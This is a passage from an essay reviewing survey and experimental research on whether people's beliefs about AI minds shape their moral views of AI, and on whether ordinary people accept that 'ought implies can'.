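It is hard to see why someone who really assumed that AI had created many jobs would think this was bad. Some participants may have been unable to set aside their belief that it would never happen, and others may have reacted to the word "AI" and ignored the rest of the sentence. There are also more reasonable explanations, such as not wanting a machine involved in one's friendships even if it improved them. But if people's doubts or dislikes did affect these ratings, collapse may be present in the value answers even though it is hard to find in the forecasts.

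### Forecasts are only one kind of capacity judgment

The German questions also address collapse only in part, because they are about what will happen, which is different from what AI can do. A German who doubts that AI will administer justice by the mid-2030s may think the software is incapable of it, or may think it is capable but expect parliament to forbid it. In the second case, her forecast already involves an entitlement, because it depends on what she believes other people will allow AI to do.

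The value question asked people how positive AI in a given role would be, not whether it ought to exist or be permitted. Their ratings still differed between roles. They rated AI that carries out medical diagnoses at +16.0% and AI that decides on treatments at −15.1%, though they thought both were likely.

A few of the 71 scenarios describe abilities, such as AI being able to recognise, understand and empathise with emotions. The public was close to neutral on whether this would happen (−3.7%) and rated the prospect somewhat negatively (−14.8%). These are average ratings, so they cannot show whether the people who doubted it were the same people who disliked it.

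### Forecasts about sentient AI

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) examined Americans' forecasts about AI and their views of what it is like now. It used answers from 2,401 US adults in the 2021 and 2023 waves of AIMS. Participants imagined a future in which AI with feelings had become widespread, and rated six statements about it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). On average, they most expected people to use such AI as subjects in scientific and medical research (3.43) and to exploit its labour (3.25). They least expected people to treat it cruelly (2.79).

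The researchers also measured mind perception by asking how far today's robots and AIs experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and are rational. People who saw more mind in current AI gave higher ratings to all six statements, even after the researchers controlled for age, politics, perceived threat and other differences, though the standardised weights were modest (0.14 to 0.21). These people more strongly expected cruelty and exploitation, and also more strongly expected AI's welfare to be an important social issue. This resembles the German finding that people who expect more see both more risk and more benefit. Seeing a mind in AI therefore seems to be more than a way of liking it, since we might expect people who simply like AI to give higher ratings to hopeful forecasts and lower ratings to grim ones.

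Whether Americans expected people to mistreat sentient AI had little to do with whether they wanted governments to prevent its development. Pauketat and colleagues combined support for global bans on developing sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids into one measure. This measure had a correlation of 0.00 with expecting exploitation and with expecting cruelty, but 0.47 with seeing AI as a threat.

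The zero correlation between supporting bans and expecting cruelty can also hide a weak relationship, because people who see more mind in AI expect more cruelty but are slightly less inclined to support bans. When the researchers controlled for this and other differences, support for bans predicted expecting cruelty, with a weight of only 0.05. Political values also mattered a little. Liberals rated all six statements higher than conservatives did, including those about cruelty and exploitation, so people's expectations were not wholly independent of their moral outlook.

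Three of the six statements are also hard to classify as forecasts. They concern the extent to which AI welfare is "an important social issue" in this future world, whether advocacy for AI rights is "necessary", and whether it is "important" to reduce the proportion of unhappy sentient AIs. A participant who said that advocacy would be necessary might have been predicting a political campaign or saying that machines with feelings would deserve one.

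## The view that people treat a mind as a reason for moral standing

A link between what people believe AI can be and how they think it ought to be treated is most plausible when the question is what they owe it. Something has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake, so believing that a machine can suffer is an obvious reason to think it has moral standing. Experiments support this link, but it is weaker than this reasoning suggests. People who accept that an AI can feel often think they owe it little, and they seem to care about how it behaves as well as what it feels.

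### Agency and experience

Most of this research builds on a study by the psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in which participants rated the minds of more than a dozen targets, including people of various ages, chimpanzees, dogs, frogs, God and a robot. As Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) summarise in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, participants thought that targets with more agency deserved more blame for their actions, while those with more experience deserved more protection from harm. They attributed some agency but little experience to the robot. This implies that people may be more willing to hold a robot responsible for misconduct than to protect it.

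General approval does not easily explain this pattern. If people approve of something, they should want both to protect it and to forgive it, whichever mental capacities it has. If people instead infer how to treat a being from its mental capacities, that explains why planning and self-control matter for blame, while pain and fear matter for protection. But the study compared different kinds of beings, such as frogs and God, which differ in more than their minds.

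Reinecke and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They told 156 US adults about a boy called Matt who pushes Drew to the ground and, in a second story, calls Drew a mean name. Depending on the group, Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Participants rated how badly Matt had hurt Drew. They also rated Drew on four capacities for agency, such as planning, and four for experience, such as fear. The researchers gave the same task to 116 children aged 4 to 13. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, were as follows:

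| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: how badly Matt hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: how badly Matt hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |

Adults saw the robot as fairly capable but unfeeling, and as no easier to hurt than the toy. Children thought it was about as capable as the boy and had considerable feelings. In an exploratory analysis of the adults' answers, attributing experience to Drew strongly predicted saying that Matt had hurt him (a weight of 0.77), while attributing agency did not significantly predict it (−0.14).

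The figure of 0.77 is weaker evidence about moral standing than it seems, because whether Matt hurt Drew depends on what Drew can feel. The analysis therefore mostly connects one capacity judgment with another. Reinecke and colleagues recognised that a person might accept that something can suffer without caring that it does, so in a later experiment they asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was "okay" for Matt to act as he did. Children who attributed more experience to Drew were less likely to think it was okay, but the weight was only 0.24. Agency also mattered, with a weight of 0.13.

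The adults' views about punishment fit the theory less well. They thought the robot and the toy bear were equally incapable of feeling and that Matt had hurt them equally little. Yet they wanted about half a point more punishment, on the same scale, for attacking the robot than for attacking the bear. They may have seen the robot as expensive property, or given some weight to its agency.

Older children attributed less experience to robots than younger children did, and found it more acceptable to mistreat them. In another experiment, 151 children could share four tokens, worth prizes, with a child, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Children who attributed more mind to a recipient tended to give it more, even after the researchers adjusted for what the recipient was. So beliefs about minds and moral concern seem to decline together as children grow up, as we would expect if children treat a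 mind as a reason for moral concern. But children also learn in these years that adults regard robots as machines, which could explain both declines. Some of the sharing may also have been play or politeness, since some children gave tokens to the rock and all of them chose in front of an experimenter.

### Changing what people believe about an AI

A better test is to change what people believe about an AI's mind and see whether their moral views change too. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments, 2,702 US adults from Prolific read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information.

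The researchers varied whether Corion was autonomous (acting independently and setting its own goals) and whether it was sentient (able to sense and feel). For example, when a cool breeze reached the room, the autonomous Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure. Comparison groups read that Corion could not do these things. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

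Participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about how people should treat "robots/AIs" in general, whether fairness considerations apply to them, and whether they may harm people. Participants also said whether they supported the three global bans that AIMS asks about, including a ban on developing sentient AI.

The first experiment varied autonomy and the second varied sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so Corion could have autonomy, sentience, both or neither. The table gives effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. The effects for the fourth experiment, the largest of the four, are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

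| Effect on | Autonomy (experiment 1) | Sentience (experiment 2) | Autonomy (experiment 4) | Sentience (experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attributed to Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| Support for treating AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (borderline) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Belief that fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Belief that AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.11 | Not significant |
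| Support for bans | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 | Not significant | Not significant |

Both capacities raised moral consideration for AI. Collapse cannot easily explain this, because reading about the autonomous Corion also made people think AI was more dangerous. If the story had worked by making people like AI more, it should have made AI seem safer. Participants seem to have concluded that a machine that sets its own goals has a stronger claim to respect and is also a greater threat.

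However, mind perception theory ties protection to experience, so it does not explain why autonomy also raised moral consideration. This is partly because people infer one capacity from the other. In the first experiment, participants who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it was not. But in the fourth experiment, even when the description ruled out feelings, people who read about an autonomous Corion gave AI more moral consideration than those who read about a Corion with neither capacity. Describing Corion as having both capacities did not reliably raise moral consideration further than describing it as having one. Perhaps some participants were only deciding whether Corion was a being or a tool, and either capacity was enough for them to see it as a being.

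The effects on moral consideration were much smaller than those on Corion's perceived mind, possibly because most people treat a mind as a weak reason for moral standing. But the moral questions were about AIs in general, and someone could reasonably think that Corion deserves respect and a robot vacuum cleaner does not. The experiments therefore probably understate how much an AI's mind affects what people think they owe to that AI. On the other hand, the contrast between the stories was extreme, since people rarely learn for certain that one machine feels intense pleasure and another feels nothing.

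Pauketat and colleagues also combined the four experiments and reported average effects of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages are so large because they include ratings of Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience, which the stories described directly. They are not estimates of the effect on moral consideration.

Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in the second experiment, slightly lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI may have changed opinion between the second and third experiments, or that the third confused people by explicitly separating sentience from autonomy. Reading about one sentient assistant does not seem to reliably change people's views about policy.

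Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in the first, third and fourth experiments but did not significantly raise support for bans in any experiment, even though perceived harm and support for bans were strongly correlated. These results can't show whether people keep the two judgments apart, because the expected effect on support for bans was too small. In the first experiment the correlation was 0.51, so even if all of it reflected an influence of perceived harm, the 0.28 increase in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.14, close to the observed increase of 0.12.

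### Minds and rights on separate factors

If people make distinct judgments about an AI's mind and its moral standing, a factor analysis should separate them. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) ran one in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, using 283 US adults' answers to eight measures. These included the thoughts and emotions people attributed to current and future AI, their willingness to campaign for AI rights, and their support for policies such as forbidding cruel treatment of fully autonomous AI.

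A single-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.50 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.88 for a six-factor model. This is not quite a fair test of whether people's answers reflect a single attitude to AI, because 10 of the 38 items asked about moral concern for non-AI entities such as neighbours, refugees and apple trees.

The way the remaining items grouped together is more informative. Willingness to campaign and support for policies loaded on one factor, which Pauketat and Anthis call practical consideration, along with answers about fairness. Beliefs about emotions in current AI formed another factor, beliefs about emotions in future AI a third, and beliefs about thinking a fourth. For example, all three items about campaigning had loadings of at least 0.87 on practical consideration and close to zero on future emotions. (A loading shows how strongly an answer goes with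 a factor.)

The judgments were separate but substantially correlated. People who attributed more mind to future AI were more likely to support protective policies, with a correlation of 0.60, and to be willing to campaign, with a correlation of 0.53. For current AI, the correlations were lower, at 0.43 and 0.36. This difference makes sense if people treat a mind as a reason for moral standing. Most of these protections would apply to machines that do not exist yet, so support for them should depend more on what people expect later machines to feel than on what they think of today's chatbots.

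Some of the results also support collapse. Participants who felt more respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement towards AI attributed more mind to future AI and were less inclined to exclude AI from considerations of fairness. Pauketat and Anthis divided the sample into groups with high, medium and low moral consideration for AI. The high group also attributed the most mind to AI and had the most positive feelings towards it, while the low group attributed the least mind and had the least positive feelings. A general warmth towards AI could produce all of these results.

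But compassion and respect are close to moral consideration itself, so it is unsurprising that they predict it. Anger, disgust and fear are a better test, because they should have made all the answers less favorable to AI if a single approval or disapproval lay behind them. Once the researchers controlled for people's other attitudes, these negative feelings predicted neither how much mind people saw in future AI nor whether they would exclude AI from fairness.

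The same study measured what Pauketat and Anthis call substratism, a prejudice against AI because it is not made of biological material. One item was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". People who scored higher on substratism attributed less mind to future AI and were much more willing to exclude AI from fairness. They may think machines count for less because machines cannot feel. Or they may start by believing that machines count for less and therefore doubt that machines can feel, in which case their view of AI's capacity would depend on their moral view. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

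### What people grant to AI that can feel

Researchers can avoid the question of whether AI has a mind by asking about AI that does. If feeling is a sufficient reason for moral standing, most people should then agree that they owe it something substantial. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) report the first wave of AIMS in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The 1,232 US adults who took part rated statements including these:

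- "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect." Of those with an opinion, 75% agreed.
- "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle." 48% agreed.
- "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans." Most agreed.

The third statement does not mention sentience, so someone could, without contradiction, want ordinary software to obey people and a machine with feelings to receive respect. People can also want both respect and subservience for the same being, as many do for a sheepdog. So these answers do not show that people ignore an AI's mind when they decide what it may do.

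The gap between the first two answers is better evidence that people can separate the judgments, because both statements assume the same capacity. Some of the gap may come from the phrase "moral circle", which the survey did not define. But there was a similar gap in the 2023 wave, where 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and only 38% supported granting it legal rights. People seem to consider sentience a good reason for respect but a weaker reason for legal rights.

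Comparisons with animals and the environment also show that the ability to feel is neither necessary for people's moral concern nor enough for something to receive as much concern as animals do. In the 2021 survey, people were less willing to include sentient AI in the moral circle than to include animals, which can also feel, or the environment, which as a whole cannot. Dreksler and colleagues likewise found that more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

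The respondents, who were supposing that the AI had experience, were more willing to hold it accountable than to have the law protect it. Mind perception theory would lead us to expect the reverse. The respondents may already have thought that AI has enough agency to take responsibility, in which case supposing that it had experience added little to their willingness to hold it accountable. Comparing them with a group that supposed an AI without experience would show how much the supposition affected each response.

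In AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues also found that support for bans on developing sentient AI and related technologies did not correlate with moral consideration for sentient AI. This is evidence against a single overall attitude toward AI determining both answers, because people who wanted bans should then have cared less about how others treat it. Some people probably support a ban because they fear sentient AI and others because they do not want it to suffer, which could explain the lack of correlation.

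Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared the 2021 and 2023 survey waves and found that Americans had come to see more mind in current AI and felt more threatened by it, but were no more likely to agree that sentient AI deserves respect. This is weak evidence against the view that people treat a mind as a reason for moral standing. The increase was mainly in AI's perceived ability to think analytically, which mind perception theory does not connect with protection. The statement about respect also assumes that the AI can feel, so learning more about current AI gives people little reason to change their answer.

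In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found the representative sample almost exactly neutral about the treatment of sentient AI, with an average of 3.98 on a seven-point scale across six statements. The same people leaned towards supporting bans, averaging 4.82. Since few of them thought sentient AI already exists, most were describing what they would owe a hypothetical machine. They might feel differently about one they had met and believed to be in pain.

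### Kind and cooperative AI

The finding that most favours collapse comes from *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), a conjoint experiment in which participants judged descriptions of AIs that combined several features at random. One AI might be cooperative and autonomous but lack a human-like body, while another might have one but be uncooperative. Because the combinations are random, cooperative and uncooperative AIs are alike on average in every other way. If people think it is worse to harm the cooperative ones, cooperation must be the reason.

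The researchers asked 1,163 people about AIs that varied on 11 features, and all 11 increased how wrong people thought it would be to harm the AI. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from what the researchers call prosociality, which covers expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating and making moral judgments.

A defender of collapse can point out that an uncooperative AI might suffer as much as a cooperative one. If people cared only about suffering, cooperation should make no difference, so their moral consideration seems to depend partly on whether they approve of the AI. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may give the most moral consideration only to AI with good intentions, because they often see AI as threatening. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that adults may be reluctant to grant AI moral standing partly because they think it is dangerous.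 But the autonomous Corion raised both perceived danger and moral consideration, so the first does not always reduce the second.

People may also read kindness as a sign of mind. Emotional expression is most likely to have this effect, because an AI that appears sad gives people a direct reason to think it can be sad. Cooperation may suggest that an AI understands what others want and cares whether they get it. In an experiment by Wang and Krumhuber (2018), described by Pauketat and Anthis, people attributed more emotional capacity to robots built for companionship than to robots built for commercial profit. They were also more willing to protect socially valuable companion robots from electric shocks. A robot's friendly purpose can therefore change what people believe it feels, which may explain at least some of their concern for it.

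This does not rule out a role for approval, because people may attribute feelings to a friendly robot because they like it. Moral judgments can also affect beliefs about minds in other ways. In some studies, people see more mind in a victim because someone has harmed it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by describing two AIs that both feel nothing, one helpful and one hostile. If people still thought it worse to harm the helpful one, beliefs about feelings could not be the reason. Many people think that those who treat others well deserve good treatment in return, and they might be applying that rule to a machine rather than expressing a general liking for AI.

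## Whether ordinary people think obligation requires ability

People might treat a machine's ability to feel as a reason to protect it. They might also think that a person must be able to do something to have a duty to do it, a principle known as "ought implies can". Most moral philosophers accept it, and some have claimed that everyone else does too. Since 2015, researchers have tested that claim with stories about car accidents, lifeguards and friends who turn up late.

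The principle makes ability necessary for obligation, but not sufficient. It implies that someone who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but not that every swimmer has one. Similarly, a person who accepts the principle and believes that software cannot be impartial should deny that software has a duty to be impartial. If she came to believe that software can be impartial, she would lose that reason for denying the duty but would still need a reason to assert it.

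If most people think obligation requires ability, their beliefs about what an agent can do limit what they think it is obliged to do. But if they often assign duties to people who cannot fulfil them, their judgments about obligation do not simply follow from their judgments about ability.

Philosophers also disagree about what "implies" means here. Mizrahi (2015) lists three options in *Ought, Can, and Presupposition*. "Ought" might entail "can" by its meaning, as "bachelor" entails "male". It might presuppose "can", so that telling someone to do the impossible makes no sense. Or it might only suggest "can" in ordinary conversation, and a speaker can cancel that suggestion. One clear exception would refute the first option but not the last.

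### Duties that people cannot fulfil

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments with US adults, usually with about 40 people reading each version of a story. In the first, Walter promises to pick up Brown from the airport, but on the day of the flight he has a serious car accident and is not physically able to go. Participants chose the option that best applied:

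- Walter is obligated to pick up Brown, and he is able to.
- Walter is obligated to pick up Brown, but he is not able to.
- Walter is not obligated to pick up Brown, but he is able to.
- Walter is not obligated to pick up Brown, and he is not able to.

80% of participants chose "obligated, but not able", which the principle seems to rule out. When asked separately, all of them agreed that Walter was literally unable to go. In another version, Walter had clinical depression instead of an accident, and 88% chose the same option. This version is a weaker test of the principle, because only 32% thought depression made him literally unable to go.

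Later experiments changed the story, the moral vocabulary and the reason for the inability:

| Story | Moral term | Chose the "but not able" option |
|---|---|---|
| A playground safety worker sees broken glass, but sudden paralysis in his legs stops him picking it up | "Ought" | 98% |
| The same story | "Duty" | 88% |
| A lifeguard cannot reach two drowning swimmers who are far apart | "Duty" | 93% |
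| A bystander sees a girl drowning, but his legs have been paralysed since birth | "Ought" | 95% |
| The same story | "Duty" | 85% |
| A bystander sees a girl drowning, but no human could swim fast enough to save her | "Ought" | 95% |

Participants were also stricter with themselves than with others. When the airport story was about "you", 89% chose "obligated, but not able", compared with 76% when it was about Walter.

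One experiment directly tested whether people's judgments of a person's duty depend on his ability. Some participants read about a bystander who could swim to a drowning girl, and others about one whose legs were suddenly paralysed. In the first group, 83% said that he was morally obligated to save her and able to. In the second, 78% said that he was morally obligated to save her but unable to. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that people separate duty from ability, since judgments of ability reversed while judgments of duty hardly changed.

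Judgments of blame, however, did depend on ability. When Buckwalter and Turri gave participants the story about Walter's accident with options about blame instead of obligation, 97% said he was not blameworthy and not able to go. The researchers suggest that ordinary morality accepts "blame implies can", and that philosophers may have mistaken this for "ought implies can". The principle would need to specify when the person must have been able to act because, as Cohen (2017) points out in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, an assassin can deserve blame today for killing a king whom he can no longer kill.

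Mizrahi got similar results. He gave 93 people one of four short stories about a missed appointment. In some of the stories, the person was accidentally locked in a room. Participants agreed more that the person ought to keep the appointment than that she could. In a second study, which Cohen describes, a professor promises to meet a student and gets locked in his classroom. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 2.03 that he can keep his promise, 3.64 that he ought to, and 2.6 that he is to blame.

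In *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi (2018) report a much larger experiment, in which they asked 1,070 people about a train passenger who stays seated when someone on crutches boards. Participants tended to agree that the passenger ought to give up the seat, even when he was asleep. But they also tended to agree that the sleeping passenger could give it up, with a median rating of 5 out of 7, so the result is weaker evidence against the principle that "ought" implies "can" than the experiment's size suggests. When the passenger was a man called Alex, sleep lowered the median "ought" rating from 6 to 5, as we would expect if people accepted the principle. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues conclude that the principle is not intuitive, but that no experiment has refuted it.

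### Inability that is a person's own fault

Walter did not choose to have an accident. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it matters why a person cannot keep a promise.

In their first experiment, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, and the drive takes 30 minutes. In one version, he leaves at 11:30 and his car unexpectedly breaks down. In the other, he decides he does not want to have lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read both versions and said whether, at 11:45, it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% denied this, but when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed.

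Adams cannot arrive on time in either version, so something other than his ability must explain the difference in the answers. The obvious candidate is that he is to blame for being late in only one version.

In the second experiment, Adams promises to meet his boss on a noon train, but his car breaks down on the way to the station. Participants rated whether he ought to keep his promise, whether he could, and whether he was to blame for breaking it. Their "ought" ratings correlated with their blame ratings but not with their "can" ratings. In the third experiment, blame affected judgments about moral obligations, but not judgments about what someone ought to do to satisfy their own desires.

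Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, argue that these results show that "ought" does not entail "can". Competent English speakers who know that Pat is not male will not call Pat a bachelor. If "ought" entailed "can" in the same way, they would not say that Adams ought to do what they know he cannot do. But many participants did say this, and one explained, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

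The contrast between the two lunch stories is better evidence than the correlations. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) found that, among participants in the second experiment who denied that Adams could keep his promise, "ought" ratings had a correlation of 0.24 with blame and 0.07 with ability. But these participants all thought that Adams was unable to go, so their ability ratings varied only in how strongly they thought so, which left little variation for "ought" to correlate with. The same analysis of the third experiment gave correlations of 0.40 with blame and 0.32 with ability.

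Blame is a form of disapproval, so these experiments also bear on collapse. Disapproval of Adams seems to have made people more willing to say that he ought to come, but no more willing to say that he could. In a similar story about a trip to the cinema, almost everyone denied that the late friend could still arrive on time. If a single feeling determined both answers, both should have changed. But the stories gave the time of day and the length of the journey, so feeling could hardly affect judgments of ability. People have much less information when they judge whether AI could sentence a defendant fairly.

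### What participants meant by "obligated, but not able"

Kurthy and colleagues argue that Buckwalter and Turri's participants were summarising the story. Walter's promise obliges him to go to the airport, and then an accident stops him. "Obligated, but not able" describes these events in order, so someone could choose it even if they thought the accident cancelled the obligation. The instruction to choose the option that "best applies" may also have made the question look like a test of reading comprehension.

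To test this, they gave 123 people the airport story with three versions of the options:

| Wording of the two main options | Obligated | Not obligated |
|---|---|---|
| "Obligated, but not able" or "not obligated, and not able" | 88% | 12% |
| The same options with inability first, such as "not able, but obligated" | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| "Obligated, even if not able" or "not obligated, because not able" | 5% | 88% |

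Reversing the two halves of the sentence cut the share of participants who said Walter was obligated by about 40 percentage points. The order should not have mattered if they had meant that he was still obligated after the accident.

In a second study, participants chose from the original options and were then asked what they had meant. Of the 31 who accepted that Walter was literally unable to go and chose "obligated, but not able", 23 said they did not mean he was still obligated after the accident. One explained that Walter was obligated "until he became physically unable to do so".

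They then rewrote the task. Participants first confirmed that the person was unable to act. The researchers told them that there was no correct answer and asked for their opinion, offering only two options: that the person is "still" obligated, or that he is not. The share who said "not obligated" was as follows:

- Walter's trip to the airport: 126 of 127 participants.
- The broken glass: 86%.
- The lifeguard and the two swimmers: 79%.
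- The drowning girl: 73%.

When Kurthy and colleagues removed "because" and "even if" from the question about broken glass, 84% said that the worker was not obligated, compared with 88% when those words were left in. So the word "because" in "not obligated, because he is unable" seems to have pushed few people, if any, towards the principle.

The share who said "still obligated" grew as the stakes rose. Participants' explanations suggest that many did not think they were requiring the impossible. Some said the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers. About half of those who said the paralysed bystander was still obligated to save the girl seem to have thought he was merely frightened and could overcome his fear. Others appeared to reject the principle that obligation requires ability, including one who wrote that the obligation to save the girl "is still there, even if he can't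 move".

Kurthy and colleagues also interpret several ambiguous answers in the principle's favour. For example, some participants said that removing glass was simply the worker's job. The researchers suggest that these participants may have meant only that such jobs normally carry this duty. But the participants may equally have meant that the worker still had the duty.

Cohen thinks confusion about timing can also explain why 60% of participants said that Adams ought to meet Brown after deliberately staying at home. He cites a follow-up by the philosopher Michael Hannon, in which 70% of participants gave this answer. Hannon then asked participants to choose a fuller statement of their view, and 58% of those who had given this answer chose the statement that Adams ought to have met Brown because he should have left earlier. That statement refers to a time when Adams could still have arrived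 by noon.

Cohen adds that people who want to blame someone tend to look for reasons to do so. Reading "ought" as referring to the earlier time gives them a reason, since Adams failed to do something he could have done at that time. This would explain why "ought" judgments follow blame, even if people don't believe anyone can have a duty to do the impossible.

### Participants who explained their answers aloud

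In *Intentional Inaction, Blame, and Obligation*, Thompson used interviews to investigate the same problem. He recorded participants thinking aloud while they completed questionnaires from the experiments by Chituc and colleagues, then interviewed them about their answers. Survey designers also use such interviews to test their questions.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods*, describes the main story, in which Brown has agreed to meet Adams at the cinema at 6:00. At 5:45 Brown decides he does not want to see the film and waits five minutes, so that he can no longer arrive on time. Participants rated whether at 5:50 he can make it by 6:00, whether he is to blame for not making it, and whether he ought to make it.

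Their ratings resembled the original ones. They tended to say that Brown could not make it, that he was to blame and, less strongly, that he ought to make it. But their explanations showed that almost 90% of them kept to the principle and had reinterpreted the question so that their answer made sense. Some meant that Brown ought to try to get there, and others that he should have left at 5:45, when he still could have made it.

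Thompson, who discussed the results in the comments on Schwitzgebel's article, thinks the questions about ability and blame measured what they were meant to and the problem was mostly with "ought". He points out that participants often struggled with the "ought" question and changed their answers when he asked about a specific time. If they had rejected the principle, they should have found it easy to say that Brown ought to do what he could not.

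Turri, who also commented, objects that Thompson drew conclusions about many experiments after repeating one. He also doubts that confusion can explain the difference between moral and legal obligations. When Buckwalter and Turri asked whether the paralysed bystander was "legally" obligated to save the girl, 74% said that he was neither obligated nor able to save her. Turri asks why, if "ought implies can" is part of ordinary morality, people's answers fit it for legal obligations but not for moral ones.

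The same experiment suggests a simple answer, which is that most participants thought the law did not require a rescue at all. Even when the bystander could swim, 61% said he had no legal obligation to save the girl, so most saw no legal duty that inability could remove. This also fits the idea that participants were summarising the story, since people who saw no legal obligation in it would not describe him as "legally obligated, but not able".

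### Whether "ought" describes a duty or encourages action

Turri has a theory that could explain both sets of results. In *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"* (2017), he argues that people use "ought" both to describe a responsibility and to encourage someone to fulfil it. Encouraging someone to do the impossible is pointless, but that person may still have the responsibility. When participants change their minds in an interview, they may be switching from one use of the word to the other.

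In one experiment, participants read that Alex has promised to deliver a package by 4pm and that his sister Julia tells him he ought to. In some versions she adds that it is no longer possible, and in others that it is just barely possible. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that she was encouraging Alex averaged 5.83 when delivery was possible and 4.33 when it was impossible. Their agreement that she was describing a moral obligation was almost the same, at 4.88 and 5.08.

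Turri also answered the objection about timing by having participants mark times themselves. They read that Alex had to start driving by 3pm to deliver a document by 4pm, then drew bars on a timeline to show how long various statements remained true. On average, their bars ended at these times:

- Alex can still deliver the document by 4pm: 3:16.
- It is still worthwhile to encourage him to: 3:17.
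- He still has a responsibility to: 4:09.

So participants thought that Alex's responsibility lasted almost an hour longer than his ability to fulfil it. This is the best evidence that some duties continue after a person can no longer fulfil them, because the task separates the time before Alex becomes unable from the time after. But the statement about responsibility included the words "by 4pm", and some people may have drawn their bars to 4pm because that was the deadline. In another version Alex could send the document by email until 4pm, and the responsibility bar ended at almost the same time, 4:04. "Responsibility" can also mean having to answer for a failure, which Alex would have to do whether or not he could still prevent it.

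Buckwalter and Turri have another explanation for why some participants say that Walter is not obligated. People who want to excuse someone for breaking a rule sometimes deny that he broke it, so participants may say that Walter has no obligation when they mean that he is not to blame. Kurthy and colleagues accept that this could have affected their results. They asked about blame only after asking about obligation, so anyone who wanted to excuse Walter had to do so by denying that he was obligated. Offering participants the option "he still has the duty, but he has a good excuse" would help to settle this.

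### How many people reject the principle

When researchers make the timing clear, relatively few people say that someone has a duty to do the impossible. In the study that asked people what they had meant, 8 of the 40 participants who accepted that Walter was literally unable to go said this. At most 29% of Hannon's participants did, even though Adams had caused his own inability. In the rewritten tasks, the share ranged from under 1% for the airport to 27% for the drowning girl, and in Thompson's interviews it was a little over 10%. Most of these samples were small, and Turri's timelines suggest that the figures may be too low.

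Most people seem to treat inability as evidence against a duty, which supports an inferential link between obligation and ability. The meaning of "ought" probably doesn't guarantee this link, since some people make exceptions, especially when a life is at stake or when someone has caused his own inability. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* suggests that people may also rely on a quick first impression of what is possible, which can differ from their considered view.

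Most surveys record only people's first answers, which often conflict with the principle that obligation requires ability. For example, respondents might say both that AI cannot be impartial and that it ought to be. They would seem to be separating what AI can be from what it ought to be, but if asked what they meant, many might say that companies should try to make AI impartial, or should have done so before selling it.

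### What AI ought to be and what it ought to do

All the experiments described so far are about human agents, and "ought" may mean something different when people use it about AI. The principle covers statements that give someone a duty to act, such as "You ought to help others in need". Mizrahi explains that philosophers call this the "deontic" ought and distinguish it from the "optative" ought in "Little children ought to not suffer", which describes how the world should be. That sentence does not mean that children are failing in a duty, and it can be true even if they can do nothing about their suffering.

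This is the difference between what someone ought to do and what ought to be. An ideal can still create duties for people who are able to bring it about. For example, a bridge ought to be strong enough for the lorries that cross it. The bridge has no duties, but its engineers do, and their duties depend on whether they can build a stronger bridge or close the weak one.

"AI ought to be fair" can be a statement of the same kind. A respondent can agree with it, think that AI cannot be fair, and still accept "ought implies can", because she may be describing an ideal that today's systems fail to meet. The duty would then fall on the companies that build AI and the courts that use it. Even if nobody can make sentencing software fair, they can prevent it from producing unfair sentences by not using it, and its inability to be fair gives them a reason to keep it out of court.

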